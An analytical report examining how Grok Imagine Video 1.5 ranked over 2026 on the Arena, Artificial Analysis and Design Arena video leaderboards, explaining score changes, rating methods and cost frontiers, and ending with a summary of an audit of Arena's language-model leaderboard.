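Arena's December page shows no intervals. If they were about as wide as in the autumn, the Grok model's rank range would be roughly 10 to 13. The votes don't clearly rank it above or below HiDream's model, FLUX 3 or HappyHorse-1.0, but they place it behind the top nine.

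MiniMax H3, the best model with published weights, is 15 points behind Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so it should win about 48% of direct comparisons between the two. The December page also describes it as having "99% of the frontier score", but this percentage means little because only differences between scores matter. Pika's model, last on the autumn board with 997 points, had two thirds of the leader's score but should win only about 5% of direct comparisons with that leader.

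### The reversal with Seedance 2.0

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 led Seedance 2.0 by 6 points on 31 May but trailed it by 26 on 1 December. Both models were already ranked in May, so the arrival of newer models doesn't explain the change.

| Board | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Grok's lead | Previous Grok model (720p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 1,473 | 1,467 | +6 | 1,421 |
| 23 June | 1,466 ± 5 | 1,474 ± 10 | -8 | not given |
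| Autumn | 1,456 ± 4 | 1,475 ± 7 | -19 | 1,415 ± 4 |
| 1 December | 1,453 | 1,479 | -26 | 1,410 |

This means the expected win rate fell from 51% to 46%. By the autumn, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty, since the Grok model's interval ended at 1,460 and Seedance 2.0's began at 1,468.

The Grok model's score fell by 20 points over the six months, while Seedance 2.0's rose by 12. Seedance 2.0 had also been climbing before that. Its preliminary score in the spring was 1,454 points, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Most of its rise was over by 23 June, while the Grok model's score kept falling.

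Between 23 June and the autumn, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 lost 10 points, while Seedance 2.0 gained 1 and HappyHorse-1.0 lost 2, so a shift in the whole scale can't account for its drop.

Luck probably explains part of the early lead. When several models are nearly equal, the one in first place has often been lucky in its early votes. An announcement made then tends to overstate the model's strength, and the score usually falls as more votes come in.

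Chance is a less convincing explanation for the later fall. The June interval, 1,461 to 1,471, lies entirely above the autumn interval, 1,452 to 1,460. If the June votes still counted in the autumn, they made up about a third of the total, so the newer votes must have been less favourable than the autumn score suggests. If the score were a simple average of old and new votes, the newer ones would come to about 1,451, 15 points below the June score, though the real calculation is more complicated.

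One possible cause is that, after the release, people submitted prompts for different kinds of video, some of which the Grok model handles less well. Another is the change in opponents. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single strength score predicts a model's results against every opponent. If the Grok model does worse against MiniMax H3 or Wan 3.0 than its earlier results would predict, its score will fall as it is compared with them more often.

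xAI could also have changed the model without renaming it. But the previous Grok model lost 11 points over the same six months, which suggests a cause that affects both models. From the autumn to December, the two Grok models lost 3 and 5 points, while Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7, HappyHorse-1.0 and FLUX 3 each gained between 1 and 4. These last changes are small enough to be chance, but they fit the same pattern.

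The lead over the previous Grok model has shrunk less. It fell from 52 points on 31 May to 43 in December, which lowered the expected win rate against that model from 57% to 56%.

### Score against cost

Arena's December page also has a chart that plots each model's score against its median cost per video. The chart marks a "Pareto frontier", the set of models that offer the best score for their cost. A model is on the frontier if no other model has a higher score at the same or a lower cost. Five models are on it:

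| Model | Score | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 | $0.70 |
| Grok Imagine Video (previous model, 720p) | 1,410 | $0.56 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 1,307 | $0.42 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 1,263 | $0.34 |
| P-Video | 1,240 | $0.32 |

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 costs $1.12 per video and is not on the frontier, because four models score higher and cost less: the three Gemini Omni models, at $0.70 to $1.00, and HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, at $0.97. It costs 60% more than Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and voters would be expected to prefer it in 42% of matchups between the two.

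The previous Grok model stays on the frontier because every model with a higher score costs more. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the cheapest of those, costs 14 cents more per video and scores 100 points higher. Voters can be expected to prefer the older Grok model's clip in only 36% of comparisons between the two. A modest price cut by Google would remove the older Grok model from the frontier.

Arena lists costs per video, but the clips differ in length. At xAI's 720p prices, an eight-second clip costs $1.12 with Video 1.5 and $0.56 with the previous model. Agentpedia gives a price of $0.10 a second for Gemini Omni Flash, so Arena's $1.00 corresponds to a ten-second clip. Video 1.5 therefore costs 40% more per second than Gemini Omni Flash, compared with 12% more per video on Arena's chart.

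The chart also leaves out 23 of the 51 models because Arena has too little cost data for them. One is the previous Grok model's 480p version, which ranks 19th. At xAI's price of $0.05 a second, an eight-second clip would cost $0.40, slightly less than one from Seedance 1.5 Pro, which scored 78 points lower in the autumn. With complete data, the previous Grok model would probably have two places on the frontier.

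Video 1.5 would have been on this chart's frontier at its debut on 31 May, because it had the highest score and the top-scoring model is always on the frontier, whatever it costs. By 23 June it would no longer have been on the frontier, because Gemini Omni Flash scored 3 points higher and, at December's costs, was 12 cents cheaper.

### The text-to-video and video-editing boards

xAI's models have never done as well on Arena's text-to-video board. In the first half of 2026, the previous model represented xAI there. Arena (2026) ranked it sixth on 6 March, with 1,358 ± 9 points. It was eighth on 12 May, with 1,357 ± 7, on the board of Arena (2026). On 10 June, according to Agentpedia, it was tenth with 1,358 ± 6.

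Grok's score barely changed over these three months, so its rank fell because the competition got stronger. In March the leader, a Google model, was 23 points ahead, and Grok's expected win rate against it was about 47%. In May Seedance 2.0 led Grok by 100 points, which lowered the expected win rate to 36%. By June Gemini Omni Flash, also from Google, was 169 points ahead and the rate was 27%, although Omni Flash had only 2,649 votes and its score was preliminary.

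The previous Grok model was also fourth of seven on the video-editing board of 29 June, where users judge changes to an existing clip. It had 1,264 ± 8 points, 113 fewer than Seedance 2.0, which gives it an expected win rate of 34% against that model. Arena announced first place for Video 1.5 in the only one of the three video tasks where xAI was competing for the lead.

On 5 September, Arena added "grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent" to the text-to-video board. The changelog gives no score or rank for the entry, so it doesn't show whether xAI has caught up in this task. xAI's text-to-video mode also relies on its image generator. If the Arena entry works the same way, voters are judging the two models together, and even a high rank would be hard to credit to the video model alone.

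## Artificial Analysis: screened evaluators and a fixed set of prompts

Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from evaluators it has screened. Anyone can still compare clips in its public Video Arena, but those votes no longer affect any of its video rankings. The company also writes the prompts and generates the clips itself, so every model gets the same prompts, whereas users on Arena supply their own.

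### How the current method works

The current image-to-video board with sound, version 2.1, uses 1,000 prompts, each written for a particular starting image. Artificial Analysis labels every prompt with one of ten use cases, such as advertising, animation or social media, and one of ten capabilities, such as physics, camera control or lip sync. Each of the 100 possible combinations has about ten prompts. For each comparison, the company picks a combination at random, with equal probability, and then draws one of its prompts at random. The silent board has 500 prompts, and the company draws from the whole set.

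Sampling prompts evenly across categories stops the most popular kind of video from dominating the score, but it also means the mix of prompts doesn't match what people make. Architecture and real estate get as much weight as social media clips, although far more Grok users probably make the clips.

The prompts are also harder than most everyday requests. The best models all handle simple requests well, so Artificial Analysis tries to separate them by asking for things like large movements and several subjects interacting. It retires prompts that no longer separate the models. Two models can therefore be far apart on this board and still do about equally well on a simple request.

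Each model then generates a ten-second widescreen clip at 1080p. If a model can't reach that resolution or length, Artificial Analysis uses the highest resolution and longest clip the model can produce. The company never enlarges clips, so a model limited to 720p is judged on a less detailed picture. It also turns each clip's whole soundtrack up or down so that all clips are about equally loud. This prevents a model from winning because it is louder, without changing the balance between speech, music and effects.

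The evaluator sees the starting image, the prompt and the two clips, but not the models' names. Both clips play at full size in a single player, and the evaluator can switch between them. The evaluator can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. On the board with sound, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones and to judge the sound as well as the picture.

Evaluators also get short hints about what to look for, based on the prompt's use case, main capability and style. Someone judging a prompt about physics is therefore more likely to notice an object falling the wrong way. The hints may also lead evaluators to penalise faults that an ordinary viewer would miss.

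Artificial Analysis screens evaluators before they can vote. On its text-to-video boards, it also checks them during voting with comparisons that have a clear best answer, which make up about one in five. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards all votes from that session. Its image-to-video rules mention the screening but not these checks. The company describes the pool of evaluators as large but doesn't publish its size or how it recruits them, so it is hard to tell how closely their taste matches that of people who use video models.

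### Which rules applied in June

Artificial Analysis ranked Grok Imagine Video 1.5 in June, August and October under older versions of this method. On 26 October, it still described version 2.1 for image-to-video as "coming soon" and said the update would bring a new set of prompts based on the use cases and capabilities above, 1080p clips on the silent board and a wider selection of models. The June scores therefore came from different prompts, and the silent clips were apparently below 1080p.

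On 16 June, Artificial Analysis already had separate text-to-video boards with and without sound, and it based the scores on blind comparisons. Seedance 1.5 pro anchored the board with sound at 1,000 points, as it did the image-to-video board in August. Artificial Analysis gives no starting date for its rules on loudness, viewing time and headphones, so they may not have applied in June.

It is also unclear whose votes counted. In June and August, Artificial Analysis said its rankings were based on "blind user votes" in the Video Arena, which sounds like public voting. In October it said the scores for videos with sound used only screened evaluators' votes, while the scores for silent videos also included public votes cast before 1 January 2026. By early December, neither leaderboard included public votes.

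Artificial Analysis may have removed public votes from the leaderboard for video with sound between August and October, or its earlier description may have been imprecise. It did remove some votes, because Seedance 2.0's total fell from 15,007 in August to 2,799 in October, and Grok Imagine Video 1.5's fell from 5,840 to 3,463. The removed votes could have been public votes, but they could also have been votes on clips or prompts that the company no longer used.

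### Second place at the debut

Several companies that sell access to AI models advertised that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis. One of them, Atlas Cloud, wrote in *Grok Imagine Video v1.5 Image-to-Video* that the model debuted at the top of the image-to-video board with a score of 1404 ± 6. Basenor, an online shop for Tesla accessories, published an article with the same rank and score, and wrote that the model scored 52 points higher than its predecessor.

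Both numbers come from Arena, and the score belonged to the previous Grok model. On 6 April, Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), which lists scores from several sites, showed that model first on Arena with 1,404 points and third on Artificial Analysis with 1,333. Another reseller, CometAPI, combined the two sites into one leaderboard called "Artificial Analysis / lmarena-ai" and gave a score of roughly 1,404 to 1,467.

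A score of 1,404 would be too high for either of Artificial Analysis' image-to-video boards. The leader on the board with sound had just under 1,200 points throughout the summer. The leader on the silent board had 1,356 in April and 1,365 in August.

The best dated evidence puts the model second. On 8 June, five days after the API preview, the newsletter RCTV reported these scores from the leaderboard for video with sound: 1,194 for Seedance 2.0, 1,110 for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and 1,094 for HappyHorse-1.0. It added that xAI had claimed first place in its launch materials and that the leaderboard didn't support the claim. xAI's announcement of the general release on 16 June doesn't cite any leaderboard.

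RCTV labels its issues as AI-generated, so its figures need checking. They agree well with the scores Artificial Analysis showed on 24 August, when Seedance 2.0 had 1,191 points, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 had 1,111 and HappyHorse-1.0 had 1,084. The 22 June issue is less reliable. It again ranked the Grok model second, with 1,113 points, but said the score had "settled" from 1,404 on 8 June, while RCTV's 8 June issue gave 1,110.

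Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was second, 84 points behind Seedance 2.0. With that gap, evaluators should prefer the Grok clip in about 38% of direct comparisons between the two. Arena's voters rated the models almost equally at the time. Even if the Grok model's score was unusually high for a few days before 8 June, it is unlikely to have closed a gap of that size.

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 would probably have debuted in third place if Artificial Analysis had ranked Google's Gemini Omni Flash from the start. Google released that model in May, but it was missing from the top three that RCTV reported on 8 and 22 June. By August it was on the leaderboard with 1,182 points, 71 more than the Grok model.

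Grok's rank on the silent board in June is less certain. WinBuzzer's figure of around 1,330 points, published on 18 June, most likely comes from that board. Seedance 2.0 had 1,356 points there in April and 1,337 in August, so it was probably still ahead of Grok in June. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that HappyHorse-1.0 also led the silent board in the spring. Grok is therefore unlikely to have ranked first without sound either.

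The claim may owe something to the previous model too, which really did debut in first place on Artificial Analysis.

### Fourth place in August, with and without sound

On 24 August, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was fourth on both image-to-video boards. It had 1,328 points on the board without sound and 1,111 ± 8 on the board with sound, where its rank range was 4 to 5 because Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.1 was five points behind.

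Grok Imagine Video 1.5's score with sound had hardly moved since June, when it was 1,110 and then 1,113. The model dropped two places because Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax H3 joined the board above it. On Arena, its score fell by 7 points in the first three weeks and kept falling. Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set of prompts, so its scores don't shift when users start asking for different kinds of video. The difference between the two leaderboards fits the idea that a change in users' prompts caused some of the decline on Arena, but doesn't prove it.

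The next table compares the scores of the five models that ranked highest on the silent board. The last two columns convert the score gaps into the share of direct comparisons that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 should win.

| Model | Score with sound | Score without sound | Grok 1.5's expected win rate with sound | Grok 1.5's expected win rate without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,191 | 1,337 | 39% | 49% |
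| MiniMax H3 | 1,184 | 1,346 | 40% | 47% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,182 | 1,365 | 40% | 45% |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,328 | – | – |
| Grok Imagine Video (previous model) | 1,076 | 1,325 | 55% | 50% |

Only the differences between scores in the same column are meaningful. Without sound, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 scored close to Seedance 2.0 and almost the same as its own predecessor. With sound, it scored well above its predecessor but far below the three leaders.

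### Whether better sound explains the improvement

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 led the previous model by 35 points with sound but by only 3 without it. The simplest explanation is that xAI mainly improved the sound.

The larger gain with sound is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two scores with sound had margins of ± 8 and ± 6. If their errors are independent, the gain was 35 ± 10 points, since √(8² + 6²) = 10. Artificial Analysis' scores changed slightly within the same day as more votes arrived, and another copy of the board from 24 August shows a gain of 34. The silent scores came without margins. If they were about as precise, the silent gain was 3 ± 10 points, and the gain with sound was 32 ± 14 points larger.

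The previous model's ranks also suggest that sound was its weakness. In August it was 11th in image-to-video with sound but fifth without. On 16 June it was 11th in text-to-video with sound and fourth without. Seedance 2.0 was 133 points ahead of it in text-to-video with sound, but 40 ahead without.

Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), by contrast, led the previous Grok model by 15 points in text-to-video with sound and by 17 without, so sound made little difference there. The large gap to Seedance 2.0 may therefore be due more to how good ByteDance's sound is than to how poor Grok's was.

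xAI's own description fits the explanation only in part. The company claimed clearer and better synchronised speech, but it also claimed more convincing movement with fewer distortions. Evaluators watching silent clips should have been able to see better movement, yet they barely preferred the new model. A visual gain of about 10 points would still be compatible with the votes, and would raise the expected win rate to only 51%.

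Other differences between the boards could have contributed:

- Silent clips may be harder to tell apart. The same four models led both boards in August, but first and fourth place were 80 points apart with sound and only 37 without. If every gap on the silent board were about half as large, a gain of 35 points would shrink to about 16. That is still more than 3, so this could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.
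- The prompts may differ. In version 2.1, the two boards have separate sets, and two of the ten capabilities concern sound or speech. If the August boards also had separate sets, the new model could have gained on the kinds of scene that appeared more often with sound.
- Sound and picture are hard to separate when someone speaks. A clip with poor lip sync looks wrong only if the viewer can hear the words. Better mouth movements could therefore raise the score with sound and leave the silent score almost unchanged, although the improvement is partly in the picture.

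Resolution is a poor explanation, because both Grok models offered the same maximum of 720p until the end of July. Old public votes can't directly explain the small gain on the silent board either, because the previous Grok model came out in January and, according to the October rules, the public votes on that board were all from before 2026.

Better sound, including better synchronisation with the picture, is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain on Artificial Analysis. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 still remained furthest behind in sound, with Seedance 2.0 leading it by 80 points with sound and 9 without. The 52-point gain on Arena doesn't help show how much sound contributed, because Arena has no separate silent board.

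### Ninth place in October on a new scale

On 26 October, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked ninth on the board with sound, with 1,067 ± 17 points and a rank range of 9 to 10. The new anchor, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), was fixed at 1,000 points. It had scored 1,072 in August, so this change alone would have lowered every score by 72 points. The Grok model's score fell by only 44, so its lead over Kling grew from 39 points to 67.

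That would be a real improvement only if Kling was equally strong on both boards, and the other models' scores suggest that it wasn't. The table covers Grok and the eleven other models that both boards list by name.

| Model | August | October | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse V6 | 1,065 | 1,024 | 41 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,084 | 1,042 | 42 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,067 | 44 |
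| MiniMax H3 | 1,184 | 1,140 | 44 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 1,060 | 1,016 | 44 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | 1,106 | 1,061 | 45 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,084 | 1,028 | 56 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,073 | 1,017 | 56 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | 1,060 | 1,004 | 56 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,191 | 1,121 | 70 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1,072 | 1,000 | 72 |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | 1,039 | 967 | 72 |

If only the anchor had changed, every score would have fallen by 72 points. Most fell by less, so most models rose relative to Kling, and the Grok model's gain was not unusual. Its lead over HappyHorse-1.1 grew from 5 points to 6, and it stayed 73 points behind MiniMax H3.

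Whether Grok seems to have improved therefore depends on the reference model. Its October score of 1,067 is equivalent to 1,139 on the August scale if we add back the 72 points Kling lost, a rise of 28, but only 1,112 if we add back the 45 points HappyHorse-1.1 lost, a rise of 1. It is fairer to use all eleven other models, which lost 54 points on average. That puts Grok's October score at 1,121, which is 10 points above its August score and within the ± 17 margin, so there is no good evidence that it became stronger or weaker.

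Grok fell five places between August and October because of newer models. Three models were above it in August. By October, Artificial Analysis had dropped one of them, Gemini Omni Flash, and added six that ranked above Grok. No model that had been below Grok in August overtook it.

The Grok model trailed the leader by 80 points in August and 73 in October, so its expected win rate against that month's leader rose only from 39% to 40%. Seedance 2.0's lead over Grok shrank from 80 points to 54. The previous Grok model was no longer on the board in October, so the gain between the two Grok versions can't be recalculated for that month.

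The Grok model's margin widened from ± 8 in August to ± 17 in October. The model had about 40% fewer votes in October, and margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so the drop in votes should have widened the margin only to about ± 10. The rest of the increase probably comes from the new statistical method Artificial Analysis uses for its newest boards, which also includes the uncertainty in every other model's score in each model's interval.

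That makes the intervals a poor guide to the models' order. Some of the uncertainty concerns the anchor, and an error there moves every other score together without changing any model's rank. Arena's rule, which compares the ends of the intervals, would give the Grok model a rank range of 8 to 12 on this board. Artificial Analysis' range of 9 to 10 is much narrower, which suggests that the company had already switched to simulating the whole leaderboard.

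### Whether the resolution changed as well

The 1080p price listed for the Grok model in October doesn't establish that evaluators watched 1080p clips. On the October leaderboard, Artificial Analysis added "720p" to the name of FLUX 3 Max and "768p" to that of MiniMax H3, but gave the Grok entry no such label. If the company labels the models it tests below 1080p, the Grok clips were probably at 1080p by then. But the labelling may not be consistent, because the Grok entry also had no label in August, when Seedance 2.0 was marked "720p".

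If Artificial Analysis did switch to sharper clips, this made little visible difference to the Grok model's score, which changed about as much as those of HappyHorse-1.1 and Vidu Q3 Pro. The score of Seedance 2.0, whose changed label and price suggest a move to 1080p, fell more than most. Evaluators may care less about resolution than about movement and sound, or the clips may not have changed.

### The move to version 2.1

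Artificial Analysis introduced version 2.1 for image-to-video between 26 October and early December, so the Grok model's ninth place came from the old prompts. Its rank could rise or fall under the new ones even if the model stays the same. Its clips should now be at 1080p on both boards, which removes one disadvantage against rivals such as Kling. But the new prompts describe more complicated scenes, which several of the newer models may handle better.

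The top of the field doesn't seem to have changed much by November. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarised a ranking that the technology site MarkTechPost had based on Artificial Analysis' scores. At least one model with published weights was in that ranking's top three for quality, most likely MiniMax H3, which had led the leaderboard for video with sound in October.

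The new version could also show more clearly whether sound is still holding Grok Imagine Video 1.5 back. Artificial Analysis now publishes separate rankings for each use case and capability once they have enough votes. The capabilities include synchronisation of sound effects and music with the picture, and dialogue and lip sync. Much worse results in those two than in physics or camera control would make it clear that sound is still a handicap.

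## Design Arena: tournaments between four models

Design Arena sends each prompt to four models instead of two, and the user compares the results in a short tournament. Grace Li and Kamryn Ohly, two friends from Harvard, run the site, according to *Design Arena*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed them. The site opened in 2025 and had about 5.3 million users by August 2026, the research firm Sacra estimates in its own *Design Arena*.

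Most of these people come to make something, such as a website, a logo or a video, and vote along the way. Like Arena's voters, they judge results for their own prompts. In *Launch HN*, one of the founders, writing as grace77, warned users that they might have to solve a captcha to ensure that only humans rated the results.

### One bracket, five comparisons

According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, the site picks four models at random, plus a backup, and gives them all the same prompt. The user then judges two unnamed results at a time. The following example uses invented results for four models, A to D.

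| Battle | Models | Winner | Place decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A | none |
| 2 | C and D | C | none |
| 3, winners' bracket | A and C | A | A is first |
| 4, losers' bracket | B and D | B | D is fourth |
| 5, tie-breaker | B and C | C | C is second, B is third |

Four models form six possible pairs, and this session compares five of them, leaving out A against D. A and D each take part in two comparisons, and B and C each take part in three.

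Design Arena doesn't specify which models meet in the tie-breaker, but only second and third place are still undecided. If D had beaten B in the fourth battle, C and D would have been competing for those places after already meeting in the second battle. The site counts five votes per session, so the user presumably judges that pair again.

Clips are expensive, and this format gets five votes from four of them, whereas Arena needs two clips for each vote. But all five votes come from one person and one prompt, and each clip counts in two or three of them. If a model happens to produce one badly distorted clip, it will probably lose twice.

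The methodology page presents the tournament as the site's general format. The only exception it describes is for app-building tools, which the site compares in pairs. It doesn't mention video separately, but Huge Magazine (2026) listed video among the categories in which four models compete and each bracket produces five comparisons. Image-to-video most likely works the same way, except that the user also supplies a starting image.

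### How the votes become scores

Design Arena fits its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena and Artificial Analysis do. Design Arena's *Changelog* (2025) gives the settings that the site adopted on 7 October 2025, after it found an "oversight" in its earlier Elo system:

- Every model starts with a strength of 1.0.
- The calculation stops once the strengths settle to within 0.0001, or after 200 rounds.
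- The rating scale is 400, so the win-rate formula for the other two sites applies here too.

In each round, the usual version of this calculation multiplies each model's strength by its actual wins divided by the wins expected from the current strengths. Suppose A has won three of four votes against B. Both start at 1.0, so each is expected to win two. A's strength becomes 1.0 × 3/2 = 1.5 and B's becomes 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.5. A is now three times as strong as B, so its expected wins match its actual three and the calculation can stop. On the rating scale, A leads by 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points.

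The limit of 200 rounds matters for a model that has never lost, because the calculation would otherwise keep raising its strength. In the example bracket, A won both of its comparisons, so no finite strength fits its record perfectly. This is rarely a problem once a model has hundreds of votes.

Design Arena gives every vote equal weight and doesn't filter votes afterwards, whereas Arena removes suspicious votes and Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators. Design Arena marks a model as preliminary until it has enough comparisons, typically 200, though the number varies by category. A separate threshold of 50 comparisons determines which models appear in the main bar charts. Huge Magazine gave 50 as the threshold for the preliminary mark, possibly confusing the two.

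A model takes part in 2.5 comparisons per session on average, so it needs about 80 sessions to reach 200 comparisons. Even with 200 independent votes, a model that wins about half its votes against opponents of known strength has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±48 points. Votes from the same session are not fully independent, so the real margin is probably wider. If the 200 votes carried only as much information as 80 independent ones, the margin would be about ±76 points.

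The site also publishes each model's win rate, which can give a different order from the scores. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported that the previous Grok model once had the highest win rate in video editing, 66%, but ranked third with 1,253 points. The model had probably faced weaker opponents than the two ranked above it.

### First place on 8 June

On 8 June 2026, Blockchain.News reported that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview had reached first place in image-to-video with 1,357 points. Its source was the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Design Arena also announced the rank and score in its own post.

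The Blockchain.News summary gives the 49-point lead as the margin over ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 Fast. Seedance 2.0 was therefore on the leaderboard, with about 1,308 points if the summary is right. The summary is unclear about whether the two Seedance models had the same score or only the better one was 49 points behind.

The summary doesn't mention HappyHorse-1.0, which may or may not have been on the board. If the Seedance models were next in the ranking, HappyHorse was either absent or had no more than about 1,308 points. Magic Hour's table of 6 April had no Design Arena score for HappyHorse or Seedance 2.0, so Seedance 2.0 must have joined during the nine weeks before the announcement.

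A 49-point lead means voters should prefer the Grok model's clip in about 57% of direct comparisons. The lead was the model's best result against Seedance 2.0 on any of the three sites. Around the same time, it led Seedance 2.0 by 6 points on Arena and trailed it by 84 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for video with sound.

Neither announcement seems to have included the number of votes, which affects how certain the lead was. The API preview had opened only five days earlier. With about 200 comparisons, the uncertainty in the Grok model's score alone would have been as large as the lead. With 1,000 independent votes for each model, the lead would have been about 49 ± 30 points, enough to put Grok ahead. First place is better supported on Design Arena than on Arena if the model had many hundreds of votes, but not if it had just passed the preliminary threshold.

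The announcement also gave an average generation time of 41.2 seconds and prices of $0.01 per starting image and $0.08 per second at 480p. It said xAI had set new Pareto frontiers in speed and price. Any top-scoring model is on both frontiers, so this doesn't mean Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was especially fast. Magic Hour's April table, which combines data from several sites, listed 23.1 seconds for the previous Grok model and 39.8 for Google's Veo 3 Fast. If the times are comparable, the new model was slower than both.

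Design Arena chose the 480p price, which suggests that it may have tested the model at that resolution. Arena's entry is for 720p, so voters on the two sites may have seen clips of different sharpness.

### The previous Grok model and its rivals

The previous Grok model had also ranked first in image-to-video. The table shows the ten highest Design Arena scores in Magic Hour's 6 April copy, and the share of direct comparisons that the Grok model would be expected to win.

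| Rank | Model | Score | Expected win rate of the previous Grok model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok Imagine Video (previous model) | 1,328 | – |
| 2 | Veo 3 Fast | 1,290 | 55% |
| 3 | Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,279 | 57% |
| 4 | Veo 3.1 | 1,276 | 57% |
| 5 | Wan 2.7 | 1,276 | 57% |
| 6 | Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1,273 | 58% |
| 7 | Veo 3 | 1,259 | 60% |
| 8 | Sora 2 | 1,248 | 61% |
| 9 | Sora 2 Pro | 1,248 | 61% |
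| 10 | Seedance 1.5 pro | 1,208 | 67% |

Unlike the other two sites, Design Arena compared Grok with Sora on image-to-video. The previous Grok model led both Sora models by 80 points, which supports the claim that Grok beat Sora on quality, at least for the earlier version. It is unclear whether Sora was still on the leaderboard when version 1.5 arrived.

The April table also shows how much a lead can depend on the site. The previous Grok model was 52 points ahead of Veo 3.1 on Design Arena but only 2 points ahead on Arena.

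Other reports give different scores for the same Grok model. Mordi, a writer for Aigazine, reported that it ranked first in all three of Design Arena's video categories, with 1,354 points in image-to-video, 1,327 in text-to-video and 1,281 in video editing. The article is undated but was most likely written in early 2026, because it compares Grok with Sora and Veo 3.1 and doesn't mention Seedance 2.0.

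| Category | Reported scores of the previous Grok model |
|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 1,354 (undated) and 1,328 (6 April) |
| Text-to-video | 1,351 (at its debut), about 1,337 and 1,327 (both undated) |
| Video editing | 1,253 and 1,281 (both undated) |

Aigazine reported the debut score of 1,351, which was 49 points ahead of the runner-up, Veo 3 Fast, at 1,302. Another Aigazine article gave a score of about 1,337 and a lead of 33 points. That article probably came later, which would mean the lead had shrunk. A model's score on Design Arena can evidently move by more than 20 points.

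### Why 1,354 and 1,357 don't mean equal quality

Version 1.5 scored 3 points higher than its predecessor on image-to-video, but the scores come from different months and are comparable only if the rating scale did not shift between them. If it did not, the lead implies an expected win rate of just over 50% against the predecessor, which would suggest that version 1.5 was hardly better.

Design Arena says in its methodology that it normalises the strengths, but it doesn't describe an anchor there or explain what it keeps constant. Its formula, 400 × log₁₀(strength), would give a model of strength 1 a score of 0, but nearly all the scores in the April table are above 1,000. The site must therefore add a constant or normalise to a much higher strength.

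Suppose a site keeps the average score at 1,200, and its four models have 1,350, 1,250, 1,150 and 1,050 points. A new model joins that would have 1,400 points on this scale, 50 more than the leader. That would raise the average to 1,240, so the site lowers every score by 40. The former leader now has 1,310 points and the new model has 1,360.

The new model's real advantage over the former leader is 50 points, a win rate of 57%. Comparing its 1,360 with the former leader's old score of 1,350 would suggest an advantage of only 10 points, or 51%. Removing weak models would have a similar effect, because it also raises the average. Design Arena dropped six language models as "bottom performers" on 2 October 2025. If it recalculates the scale after such changes, a first-place score of about 1,350 could represent a stronger model each time.

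The voters and prompts also change, and an early score may be partly luck. The previous model's score differed by 26 points between the two image-to-video reports, compared with the 3-point gap between 1,354 and 1,357.

A fair comparison requires both models' scores from the same day, but the previous Grok model's score on 8 June is not known. However, Design Arena wrote that xAI's new model "reclaims" first place, so the previous Grok model had lost it to a rival. If that rival was still on the board on 8 June and no rival scored higher than the Seedance models, the previous Grok model had no more than about 1,308 points, and version 1.5 led it by at least 49. That is close to the 52-point gain on Arena, but this estimate depends on the accuracy of a single news summary.

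### The current position

No public report appears to give the model's image-to-video rank on Design Arena for any date after June, so its current rank is unknown. The site is still active. In November, EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reported new results for image generation and image editing. According to Sacra, Design Arena also provides its leaderboard data through an API, but users have to apply for access.

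Grok Imagine Video 1.5 has probably lost first place on Design Arena too. Several models released since June rank above it on both Arena and Artificial Analysis, and at least some of them have presumably joined Design Arena. But Design Arena can rank models in a different order from the other two leaderboards, as Grok's 49-point lead over Seedance 2.0 shows, so those leaderboards are a weak guide to how far Grok has fallen.

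## What research says about leaderboards built on votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a large outside audit of Arena's leaderboard for language models, then called Chatbot Arena. It did not cover the video leaderboards. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes with data on 243 models from 42 developers, and concluded that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Arena rejected many of the findings but changed some of its rules.

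### What the audit found

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and write that they began the study after Arena seemed to show a Cohere model to voters less often than rival models.

Arena's published data excludes votes on unreleased models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. This method is imperfect because a model can name the wrong company. The researchers found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could test several variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

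Meta's published entry also differed from the model people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and tightened its rules.

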